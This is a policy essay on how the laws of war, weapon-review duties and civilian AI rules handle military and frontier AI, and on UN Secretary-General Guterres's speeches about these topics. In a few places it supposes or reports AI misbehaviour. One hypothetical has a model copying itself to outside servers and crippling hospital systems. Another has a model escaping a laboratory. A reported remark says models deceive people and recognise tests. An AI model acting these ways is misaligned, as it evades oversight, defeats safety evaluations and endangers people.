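Most of international humanitarian law (IHL) applies only during an armed conflict, which means fighting between states or prolonged fighting that involves organised armed groups. A riot does not qualify as an armed conflict. The act must also be connected to the conflict. IHL covers a soldier's attack on an enemy position, for example, but not an unrelated bank robbery in the same city, which falls only under ordinary criminal law.

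A few duties also bind states in peacetime, because they would be of little use if they began only once fighting had started. States must teach their soldiers the rules, pass laws to punish the worst violations, make legal advisers available to commanders and review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty to review weapons. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The British organisation that introduced the call for meaningful human control took its name from this article.

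"Means and methods" covers weapons in the widest sense and how armies use them. Poison is unlawful in itself. An accurate missile is lawful, but aiming it at a crowded market is an unlawful method. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) includes weapons an army buys "off-the-shelf" and older weapons it modifies. Lorries and office computers help an army to fight, but they are not weapons.

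Targeting software is harder to classify because it injures nobody by itself, yet a strike may depend on it. The ICRC advises officials who are unsure whether something is a weapon to ask their own government's review authority, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the same software.

### Who must review, and when

Each state has its own duty to review weapons, so a government that buys a foreign missile must review it even if the seller's government already has. The ICRC recommends starting the review as early as possible and finishing it before anyone uses the weapon. But Article 36 sets out no procedure, and no outside body checks the results. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states with any review system.

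China and Russia are parties to the protocol, but the United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. The ICRC argues that the duty applies to every state, because a government cannot avoid illegal weapons if it never checks whether its weapons are legal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) likewise treats Article 36 as a written version of an older duty to carry out legal rules in good faith. Türkiye doesn't accept this. At the expert group's last session in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, and that agreeing to the text did not mean accepting it as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

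The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, and a Pentagon directive sets further requirements for autonomous ones. A president can change a policy much more easily than a treaty. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report that Donald Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days in June 2026. The government had not published the new version by late September. The details of review in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, therefore depend largely on who is in office.

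### From a training run to a drone

Suppose a company trains a model on text and pictures from the internet so that it can write, program and answer questions about images. An army buys access to it. A contractor trains it further on thousands of hours of aerial footage until it can find military vehicles. Engineers then install a compressed version in a loitering munition, which uses it to choose targets along a road.

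| Step | Duty under IHL | Who has the duty | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company trains the model** | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Army buys access** | Review, if the army wants the model for fighting | The army's government | That military use |
| **Contractor adapts it for targeting** | Review of a new means of warfare | The government that ordered the work | The adapted system, or its use in some conditions |
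| **Army fields it in a drone** | Review before use, then distinction, proportionality and precautions in every attack | The government, commanders and operators | The drone, or a particular attack |

The laws of war don't normally cover training a general-purpose AI model, because the company training it is not a party to any conflict and a model that answers questions is not a weapon. Foreseeable misuse doesn't change that. Under the ICRC's reading of Article 36, a state has to consider only a weapon's "normal or expected use", since people can misuse almost any weapon, and the normal use of such a model is office work.

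The answer is different if a defence ministry pays for the training run because it wants a targeting system. The government is then studying or developing a means of warfare, and its duty to review its legality begins before the training does. Even so, the government's lawyers would consider whether an army could lawfully use the resulting model. If the model had many uses, they would nearly always conclude that an army could, with conditions.

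When an army buys access to a model, whether it has to review the model depends on the intended use. A model that summarises supply reports needs no review. If officers plan to ask the model which buildings to strike, a careful government would review it, and might approve it only for drafting lists that analysts then check from scratch. The ICRC recommends writing such conditions into the army's rules of engagement or operating procedures. The company can still sell the same model to everyone else.

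Lawyers have the most influence over design while the contractor is adapting the model. They need to know, for example, how often the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and whether it does worse in snow, which is hard to establish for a complex system. Stop Killer Robots argues that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. A government that agreed could reject the system. But the contractor might then switch to a narrower program that only recognises vehicle shapes, and the AI company would lose one customer.

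Updates are also difficult to handle, because a state must review a weapon again if somebody modifies it after approval. If a company replaces its model every few months, an army that uses it must either test each new version or keep using an old one. This could seriously slow the army's adoption of frontier models, but it would not slow the company's work on its next model.

Once the drone is deployed, all the rules on attacks apply. It might be approved for attacks on tanks in open country but not for any attack near a town. A commander who launches it over a busy road anyway may face trial. These rules are demanding, but even if every government rejected the drone, the company could still train a larger model the following month.

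### Harm without a war

Now suppose no army bought the model. During testing, it copies itself to outside servers and disables several hospitals' computers, and patients die. There is no armed conflict, so IHL does not apply, however many people are killed. The relevant rules cover negligence, product safety and computer crime.

A war elsewhere in the country would not necessarily make IHL apply. If an army had released the model against an enemy's network and it had spread to the hospitals, IHL would cover the attack and any precautions the army had failed to take. But if the model had escaped from the company's laboratory during the war, with no connection to the fighting, IHL would still not apply. Loss of control in peacetime, one of the main reasons people want development limits, is therefore outside the laws of war, and a better interpretation of the existing rules would not change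 that.

### Arguments for a longer reach

Lawyers who want to extend the reach of IHL often invoke the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the modern version, civilians and combatants not covered by a treaty are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The ICRC wants reviewers to apply the clause when they find no other relevant rule.

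The Martens clause is useful to campaigners because they can invoke it before there is a treaty. They can cite polls against killer robots as evidence of the public conscience, and someone worried about superintelligence might hope to do the same. But the clause fills gaps within the laws of war to protect people caught up in armed conflict, and public alarm about a training run does not concern the conduct of a war.

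The clause is also weak even when applied to weapons. After praising it, the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. If the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to make a piece of software illegal. Greenwood writes in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* that the law on weapons is one of the oldest parts of the laws of war and is widely regarded as one of the least effective.

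A better argument for reaching companies comes from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to obey their rules and to "ensure respect" for them. This duty applies in peacetime and can cover what private firms do. If a government knows that a company on its territory is tuning a model for an army that regularly bombs markets, the government arguably has to try to stop the work. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained a version of this duty for autonomous weapons, under which states would have to take all appropriate steps to prevent violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction.

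The duty to ensure respect for the laws of war applies only when a government can foresee a violation. It can foresee one if a customer with a record of violations asks for a targeting tool, but not merely because a company is training a larger model that might end up in many different products. The duty could justify blocking a sale or cutting off an army's access, which would limit the use of AI rather than its development.

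Article 36 also mentions "study", so a government could start its review when it chooses which commercial model to build a weapon around. The December draft would have had states take steps against bias in data sets. An army that took this seriously would have to ask the developer what was in the training data, and a large enough customer might get developers to document their models better. Some governments let reviewers consider likely changes in the law, to avoid paying for a weapon that may soon be illegal. All this puts indirect pressure on developers, but a developer that dislikes the questions can turn down the contract.

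The remaining argument is about personal liability, since international criminal law applies to individuals, including business people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it made into mustard gas. An executive who knowingly supplied a targeting system for massacres could face a similar charge, although the International Criminal Court could not try the company. Such cases depend on what the supplier knew about the crimes, so engineers who trained a general-purpose model without knowing of the army's plans would have little to fear. The threat of prosecution might therefore deter someone from selling a system to an army, but it would do little to discourage the training of general-purpose models.

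### The purpose test for chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further than IHL. They ban development and production in peacetime and oblige each member to enforce the ban on people and companies in its territory. They are arms control treaties that support the older rules against using poison and disease in war.

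Their drafters faced a problem much like the one with AI, because many dangerous substances have ordinary uses. They solved it with a test of purpose. The 1972 convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under the 1993 convention, a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Van Anraat's chemical, thiodiglycol, is used to make some inks as well as mustard gas, so a drum of it is a chemical weapon in a mustard gas plant but lawful in an ink factory.

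A treaty could apply the same test to AI by banning models that have no peaceful justification. The ban would cover a model that a government trained solely to design nerve agents, although the Chemical Weapons Convention arguably forbids that already. It would not cover a frontier model sold for writing software and used by chemists to look for medicines, because the developer's purpose would be peaceful even if the model might also be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen or might evade its developer's control.

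Inspectors would not learn much from the size of a training run either. An inspector who finds a tonne of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory knows that something is wrong, since no vaccine needs that much. But more computation tends to make a model better at ordinary work too, so a company has a good commercial reason to use almost any amount.

Biology has the same gap. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits virologists to make a strain of flu more contagious in order to study pandemics, as long as their purpose is peaceful and justifies the quantity they produce. An accident could still be disastrous, and governments rely on laboratory safety rules to prevent one.

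People who want limits on frontier AI could borrow more from another part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, even for permitted research, and international inspectors check the facilities. This limit applies whatever the owner's intentions, and Aguirre's proposed cap on the computation that goes into a model is similar. But governments gave up little by accepting the limit on nerve agents, which have hardly any civilian use, while frontier models are the main product of some of the most valuable companies.

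### What the drafts on autonomous weapons cover

None of the recent CCW texts deals with general-purpose models. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 characterised an autonomous weapon as a single system of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. A model on a company's server has no weapon attached, so it falls outside the characterisation however well it recognises tanks. If the model is installed in an armed drone that meets the characterisation, it becomes one component of an autonomous weapon. The September 2026 version was based on capability rather than purpose, but it covered the capability of the whole weapon system.

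Regulating the components of autonomous weapons separately would be difficult. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, notes that much of the hardware and software is already on sale to anyone. Some components are intangible and may be far apart, which makes it hard to tell where an autonomous weapon begins and ends. A rule that covered every component would also cover a large part of the civilian electronics industry.

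The December draft did cover the development of the weapons themselves. States would have had to test them in realistic conditions and review any change that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets. The final text is narrower. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists references to design and development among those that negotiators removed. According to Tan, they also cut a requirement that people check AI-identified military targets before a strike. That requirement would have been relevant to the contractor's work in the example.

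Some duties that apply before a weapon is used seem to have survived. The expert group's chair described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle when presenting the result to the United Nations meeting that prepared the review conference. In its statement on the last day, Türkiye referred to a paragraph on legal reviews. Future negotiators could therefore still cover the development of weapons, although the review conference left the content of any instrument open.

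Governments have also submitted drafts. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists proposed elements of a legal instrument from Pakistan and draft articles from a group that includes Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan. The titles of both limit them to autonomous weapons. The ICRC proposal to ban the development of autonomous weapons triggered by a person would apply "in all circumstances", including in peacetime. The ICRC proposed this partly because police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire such weapons. No proposal in these talks has gone much further, and this one still covers only weapons.

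Some of the wording was meant to protect research. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* quotes the phrase "shall not hamper progress in or access to civilian and military research and development" from an earlier proposal. This gives the confinement account some support, because negotiators evidently thought about civilian technology and wanted to leave it alone. The support is weak because the drafts contained no limit on general-purpose models for anyone to remove, and no sign that a government had wanted one and settled for rules on weapons instead.

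### What a new treaty could do

International humanitarian law cannot limit the training of civilian models because it regulates how parties to a conflict treat each other and the people around them. Its test for a weapon is whether an army can use it lawfully. A rule against building a dangerous model in peacetime, for peaceful reasons, would have to come from another body of law.

States are free to write a treaty that limits the development of general-purpose AI. The landmine treaty already bans developing a weapon as well as using it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in part because the fallout was harming people even when nobody used the bombs in war. Governments could restrict very large training runs on the same reasoning, by requiring a licence above a certain amount of computation or by banning some runs outright.

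The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would be an odd place to negotiate limits on frontier AI. It exists to restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, and its parties have agreed only to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. A treaty on frontier AI would need technical thresholds, inspectors with access to data centres, and the agreement of the United States and China. Its drafters would also have to decide whether to cover models that armies train for themselves, which civilian AI rules usually exclude.

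## Why do civilian AI rules leave out military and national security uses?

The EU AI Act lets police run live face recognition on street cameras only for a few serious purposes, and only with permission from a court or an independent authority. An army that runs the same software purely for defence needs no permission under the Act, because the Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's new AI bodies have similar military exclusions.

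Most of these exclusions reflect limits on the institutions' authority, and some of those limits are much older than the campaign against autonomous weapons. The exclusions also affect frontier AI less than one might expect, because rules for a model's developer usually still apply when an army is one of the customers.

### The wording of the exclusions

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current text of the EU AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. It also does not affect member states' powers over national security. If the French army buys analysis from a system that runs in Canada and is not on the EU market, the Act doesn't apply to that system either.

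The word "exclusively" means that the Act covers a targeting tool sold to both the army and the police, but not one made only for the army. The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a targeting program. It doesn't mention general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate rules. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, rewriting two paragraphs of Article 2 and adding another, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

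The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. Each government may choose whether to apply it to national security activities, but must obey international law, including human rights law, either way. So the convention does not cover an artillery unit's targeting software, but a government could apply it to the software its spies use to search phone records.

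Opinio Juris's *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". However, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention still covers systems with both security and ordinary uses insofar as they are intended for the ordinary ones. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

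The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three members.

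The UN deals with civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. In August 2025, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited the activities of both to "the non-military domain". Eight months earlier, the Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, addressed military AI at every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning; it "does not cover" civilian AI. In that resolution, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General for a report focused on matters other than autonomous weapons, which states were already discussing under the CCW.

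This division is hard to apply to a frontier model. Suppose a company trains a model that office workers and air force planners will both use. The panel may assess the model's risks in the office but not in the air force. Resolution 79/239 covers the development of AI "applied in the military domain", but the company may not know during training that an air force will buy the model. Neither resolution clearly provides for assessing the model as a whole.

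In practice, the exclusion only reduces scrutiny, because neither resolution restricts anyone. The panel's annual summary must be "non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue meets for up to two days a year.

### How the UN limit hardened

Over three months, the drafts of resolution 79/325 turned a phrase that had described an earlier agreement into a limit on what the new bodies may do. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* gives the dates of the drafts.

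| Text | Date in 2025 | What was non-military |
|---|---|---|
| **Second revision** | 4 June | The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement to create the two bodies |
| **Third revision** | 24 June | The resolution itself |
| **Fourth revision** | 17 July | The resolution and the activities of the panel and the Dialogue |
| **Final resolution** | 26 August | The same as in July |

The second revision, in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact's aims. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, still warned on 17 June in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the wording might leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses.

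A week later, negotiators made the limit stricter. In the UN's third revision, the resolution "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. A panel member might still have argued that this covered only the resolution, not the panel's later work. The fourth revision ruled out that argument by naming the activities of both bodies.

The drafts don't show which governments asked for these changes. Negotiators were also making other parts of the text less demanding. In June they planned a further resolution on AI governance, in July a declaration, and in August consultations on "common understandings". They did strengthen some provisions. For example, candidates for the panel were at first encouraged to disclose conflicts of interest, and later required to. But the general pattern suggests that governments wanted a text nobody would object to, and leaving out the military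 helped them achieve that.

### Rules for frontier models

Governments and companies have also agreed on rules specifically for the most capable models. None of these rules has a general military exclusion like the one in the AI Act.

| Instrument | Status | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | Political declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Not mentioned |
| **Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024** | Voluntary promises by companies | Not mentioned |
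| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025** | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Not excluded separately, so the Act's scope decides |
| **California's SB 53** | Took effect in January 2026 | Partly covered, with an exception for lawful federal activity |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Partly covered, on similar terms to California |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including the United States and China expressed concern that people might misuse frontier models or fail to control them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration neither includes nor excludes military models, though people could misuse or fail to control those too.

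The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. As worded, this voluntary limit on development applies even to a model that a company trains for a defence ministry. But each company sets its own thresholds, and it could choose ones that its military work would never cross.

The EU code sets out the AI Act's duties in more detail, so it can't cover models that are outside the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one doesn't automatically count as complying with the law.

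California's law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model that evades its developer's control and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. If the US Air Force uses the model to plan a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the developer's plan does not have to cover the risk of that strike. The plan must still cover the risk of the model escaping from the developer's own servers, even if the Air Force is a customer.

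New York's legislators amended their law in 2026 to follow California's closely. Neither state gave up much by deferring to the federal government, since US states have no power to regulate the armed forces.

These rules apply mainly to developers, which helps explain why they exclude so little. Armies are usually users of AI, so lawmakers have to decide whether to cover them when regulating uses, but can leave that question open when regulating developers.

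### A model with two kinds of customer

The table shows which duties under the AI Act still apply to a company that sells a frontier model to the public across the EU and also supplies it to a member state's defence ministry. It also shows the duties of anyone else who uses the company's products.

| What happens | Duties that still apply | What falls away |
|---|---|---|
| **Company sells the model to the public** | The company's duties on the model | Nothing |
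| **Ministry uses the public chatbot for military planning** | The company's duties on the model and the public chatbot | Rules on the ministry's use |
| **Company builds a targeting tool for the ministry alone** | The company's duties on the underlying model | Rules on the tool |
| **Border police borrow the targeting tool** | The police must make sure the tool complies | Nothing, as far as police work is concerned |
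| **Company sells one tool to both the ministry and the police** | The company's duties on the tool and the model | Rules on the ministry's use |

The company's duties on the model begin when it first makes the model available on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can do this through a download, a cloud service or an app. It then has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties still apply if the company also has a contract with a ministry. For example, if tests show that the model can help a novice make a pathogen, the company must still deal with the danger.

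The rest of the table follows from *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, which explains the exclusion. The Act doesn't cover the targeting tool while only the ministry uses it, so it doesn't require the company to test whether the tool mistakes buses for troop carriers. The ministry's legal review of new weapons might require that test instead. Once the police borrow the tool, the Act applies to them, but lawmakers have postponed most duties on such high-risk systems until December 2027.

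If the targeting tool contributes to civilian deaths, it is unclear whether the company must report the incident because its model was involved, or is exempt because the tool is excluded. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or certain other harms, but does not specify how this applies when the system is military.

It is also uncertain whether the Act would apply to a separate model the company trained only for the ministry. Article 2(3) excludes only systems, so on a strict reading the Act still covers the model. But the same article protects each country's powers over national security, so the ministry could argue strongly that its model is exempt.

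Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that a company with both civilian and military customers will have to develop at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong. The company can sell a compliant system to both, and it needs a second version only if a military customer wants something that the Act forbids or makes expensive. The article also doubts that systems made solely to avoid the Act will be profitable.

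Critics worry more about tools that move from armies to civilian life. *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who thinks checking a tool when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how engineers collected the data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that armies already impose procurement and certification standards that suppliers can't ignore in practice. Those standards may well make a tool reliable in battle, but they wouldn't show whether it treats travellers fairly at a border.

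For a frontier model that is also on public sale, the military exclusion is therefore fairly narrow. The Act's exclusion of research and testing is a larger gap for people who want limits on development. The Act doesn't apply to work on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exclusion. A dangerous laboratory experiment could therefore fall outside both the Act and the convention even if it had no military purpose.

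### What caused the division?

Governments have long wanted to keep control of national security. The EU's founding treaty makes it the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act cites that rule as a reason for excluding military and national security uses. The exclusion's wording comes partly from a dispute about surveillance. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves. If a government orders a phone company to keep customers' records, EU law still applies to the order.

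According to Verfassungsblog, member states responded in 2021 by seeking a wider exception in a planned privacy law that would also cover private companies. They later obtained almost the same wording in the AI Act, where the exception applies whatever "type of entity" does the work. The EU's main data protection law also excludes national security, even though diplomats were not negotiating a surveillance treaty in Geneva. So governments evidently didn't need weapons talks to ask for such an exclusion.

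The European institutions also have limited powers over defence. EU lawmakers based the AI Act on their power to regulate the single market, while member states generally decide the common defence policy unanimously. The Council of Europe has even less power over defence, because its founding Statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its work. The AI convention repeats the Statute's wording, as its explanatory report acknowledges, and the European Commission (2025) gives the same reason for the exclusion. The Statute is 64 years older than the campaign against autonomous weapons, so the campaign cannot have caused this exclusion.

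There is better evidence that governments used the laws of war to justify an exclusion they already wanted. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it left out systems made or used exclusively for military purposes, reasoning that defence belonged to a different part of EU law. Later that year Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between member states, widened the exclusion to national security. Slovenia's text added the reason that public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI and lethal force, as quoted in a briefing by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022). Recital 24 of the final Act keeps that argument.

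The argument was weak when Slovenia made it, because international law had no specific rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2021, the CCW's review conference failed to open negotiations on any. But the exclusion predated the argument. The governments blocking binding rules in Geneva, such as Russia and the United States, also had no vote on the AI Act.

The idea that a separate forum gave governments an excuse to leave out military AI is harder to rule out at the UN. By June 2025, resolution 79/239 had given military AI its own discussions, so a delegate who wanted to keep it out of the panel could say that it belonged elsewhere. That would explain why negotiators tightened the limit so easily. But the second revision described the Global Digital Compact as already non-military, and governments adopted the Compact in September 2024, three months before resolution 79/239. They had therefore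 separated civilian and military AI before that resolution, though not before the talks on autonomous weapons began.

The weapons campaign opposed the European exclusions, which suggests that it did not want this separation. While both texts were still being negotiated, Stop Killer Robots published *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, by Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at ECNL, and Catherine Connolly, who led the campaign's research. They called on governments to drop any blanket exemption for military and national security systems.

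They pointed out that armies use AI to recruit staff and recognise faces as well as to find targets, and that the same tools can easily be adapted for civilian use. They also warned that a government could revive a system banned in civilian life by calling it a matter of national security. They wanted armies and security services to assess how their systems would affect human rights before using them. That would have put military and civilian AI under one set of rules, but it would not have limited how companies train models.

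The confinement account is right that civilian bodies exclude military AI, but it would be wrong to blame the campaign for this. The weapons talks probably made the exclusions easier to defend. The European exclusions would very likely exist without the talks, because the institutions had their own legal reasons for them.

### The price of agreement

The best argument for the exclusions is that civilian rules might not exist without them. If EU lawmakers had tried to regulate armies through the AI Act, governments could have challenged it in court for exceeding the EU's powers, and companies would have waited to see whether any of it survived. The Council of Europe would have had to change or ignore its own Statute to regulate armies.

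The clearest comparison is between two UN resolutions. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that all 193 members accepted resolution 79/325 after eight months of negotiation. Later that year, six countries voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons in the full Assembly, even though it was not binding. Excluding military uses was probably not the only reason for the consensus on 79/325, since the panel and the Dialogue also required very little of governments. The G77 and China, a large group of mainly developing countries, had refused to support the draft in June, but their objection was that they wanted more help for developing countries.

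Critics object that civilian AI rules leave out the uses over which governments are most likely to race. Aguirre complained in 2020 that civilian bodies gave countries no practice in handling disputes over military power. How much the exemption matters depends on the kind of rule. A ban on software that scores job applicants, for example, can protect civilian applicants just as well if armies are exempt.

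A limit on development is different because a military exemption could undermine it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop civilian training runs above 10^27 operations but exempted their armed forces. Either government could give a company a defence contract and have the same engineers train a larger model on the same chips. Inspectors could not check, because the exemption would keep them out of the data centre. Each government would suspect the other of continuing and would have a reason to continue itself.

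Governments have so far mostly widened the military and national security exclusions in civilian AI rules, though they could include the armed forces later, once they trusted one another more. EU negotiators extended the AI Act's military exclusion to cover national security as well, and lawmakers kept it when they reopened the Act in 2026. At the UN, the limit to civilian uses became stricter with each of the last two revisions. The General Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

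## Did the UN Secretary-General join the two issues?

António Guterres, UN Secretary-General since 2017, often spoke about killer robots and the wider risks of AI in the same speech. In 2026 he also argued that the two were connected, because armies were using the same models as civilians. But he kept asking governments for separate rules, with a treaty for weapons and looser ones for frontier AI.

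A Secretary-General can call meetings and publish proposals, but governments decide what to do with the proposals. A speech that covers both subjects may just list them as separate worries. The connection is closer if the speaker argues that one problem can't be solved without solving the other, for example that a ban on autonomous weapons will fail unless somebody also controls the AI models inside them. It is closest if the speaker proposes one rule or body for both, such as an inspectorate with access to arms factories and AI laboratories.

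| Occasion | Request on weapons | Request on wider AI | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disarmament agenda, 2018** | Keep humans in control of force, by political or legal means | Responsible innovation in general | AI treated mainly as a weapons technology |
| **Security Council and New Agenda for Peace, July 2023** | Binding treaty by 2026 | A new UN body, no date | Mentioned together |
| **Appeal with the Red Cross, October 2023** | Binding treaty by 2026 | None | Weapons only |
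| **Security Council, September 2025** | Binding treaty by 2026 | Coherent global rules, no date | Mentioned together |
| **Global Dialogue, July 2026** | Ban under international law, no date | Common baselines for frontier models, no date | Argued that both involve the same models |
| **Barbados and Security Council, November 2026** | Binding treaty, talks to start urgently | Risk framework within a year, no legal form | Argued that the civilian–military line is blurring |

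### How the 2026 deadline came about

In his disarmament agenda of May 2018, Guterres offered to help governments keep humans in control of the use of force, whether through a treaty or a political agreement. By November he was calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which he described as politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. He used almost the same words eight years later.

The 2026 deadline dates from July 2023, when the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart*, Guterres told the Council that his forthcoming policy brief, A New Agenda for Peace, would call for a binding treaty by that year. The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with IHL. Read strictly, that covers only weapons that break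 existing law, so it is narrower than the ban he usually demanded.

At the same meeting he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. This was the closest he came to proposing a joint institution, because an agency with inspectors could in principle examine both military and civilian AI models. However, he wanted governments to negotiate the weapons treaty separately, and the New Agenda proposed another process for other military uses of AI. The two bodies that governments later created, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, have no inspectors and are not allowed to deal with military AI.

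In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, appealed to governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. They wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example. People who want limits on frontier AI similarly complain that developers can't predict what their models will do. Guterres and Spoljaric raised the problem only for weapons, which is unsurprising given the ICRC's role.

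In September 2025, Guterres gave the Security Council four priorities, which Mishra lists in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* as human control over force, coherent global regulation, reliable information and help for poorer countries. He set a deadline only for the weapons priority, on which he wanted a legally binding instrument "by next year". On regulation, he pointed to the panel and the Dialogue as steps already under way.

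### The Geneva speech of July 2026

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres opened the meeting by setting out priorities on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He turned to weapons only after these, and acknowledged that the Dialogue "is about civilian AI".

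The Secretary-General raised weapons anyway because AI "does not respect that line", according to the UN's text of his speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He told delegates that "the same models and chips" had moved onto the battlefield, then called autonomous weapons "my main concern".

L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported this as meaning that military AI worried him more than anything else about the technology. But the remark directly follows the one about the battlefield, so he may have been saying only which military use worried him most.

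Guterres went straight from his point about shared models to calling for a ban on one kind of weapon, and did not ask governments to let the panel or the Dialogue consider military AI. His point could also have supported a case for joint rules. If an army installed a commercial model in a loitering munition, a regulator who had tested that model before its release might already know which vehicles it confuses. A limit on releasing unreliable models would protect people in war as well as in peace.

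On frontier AI, the Secretary-General asked for "common baselines", common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and standards that the world could trust. He did not say what the baselines should require, who would enforce them or what should happen to a model that fell short. He was clearer on weapons, asking for international law to ban machines that take a life without human control. But he did not mention the 2026 deadline, which was still almost six months away.

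He was vague about frontier models but much more specific about other civilian uses of AI. He said no company should deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. He also wanted companies to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the scientific panel, was more specific about the problems with frontier models. Johnson, in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, quotes him as telling the Dialogue that tests had shown models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. This is a serious problem for the common evaluations that Guterres wanted, because a regulator could approve a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and learn of the danger after millions of people had started using it.

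### What happened to the two warnings

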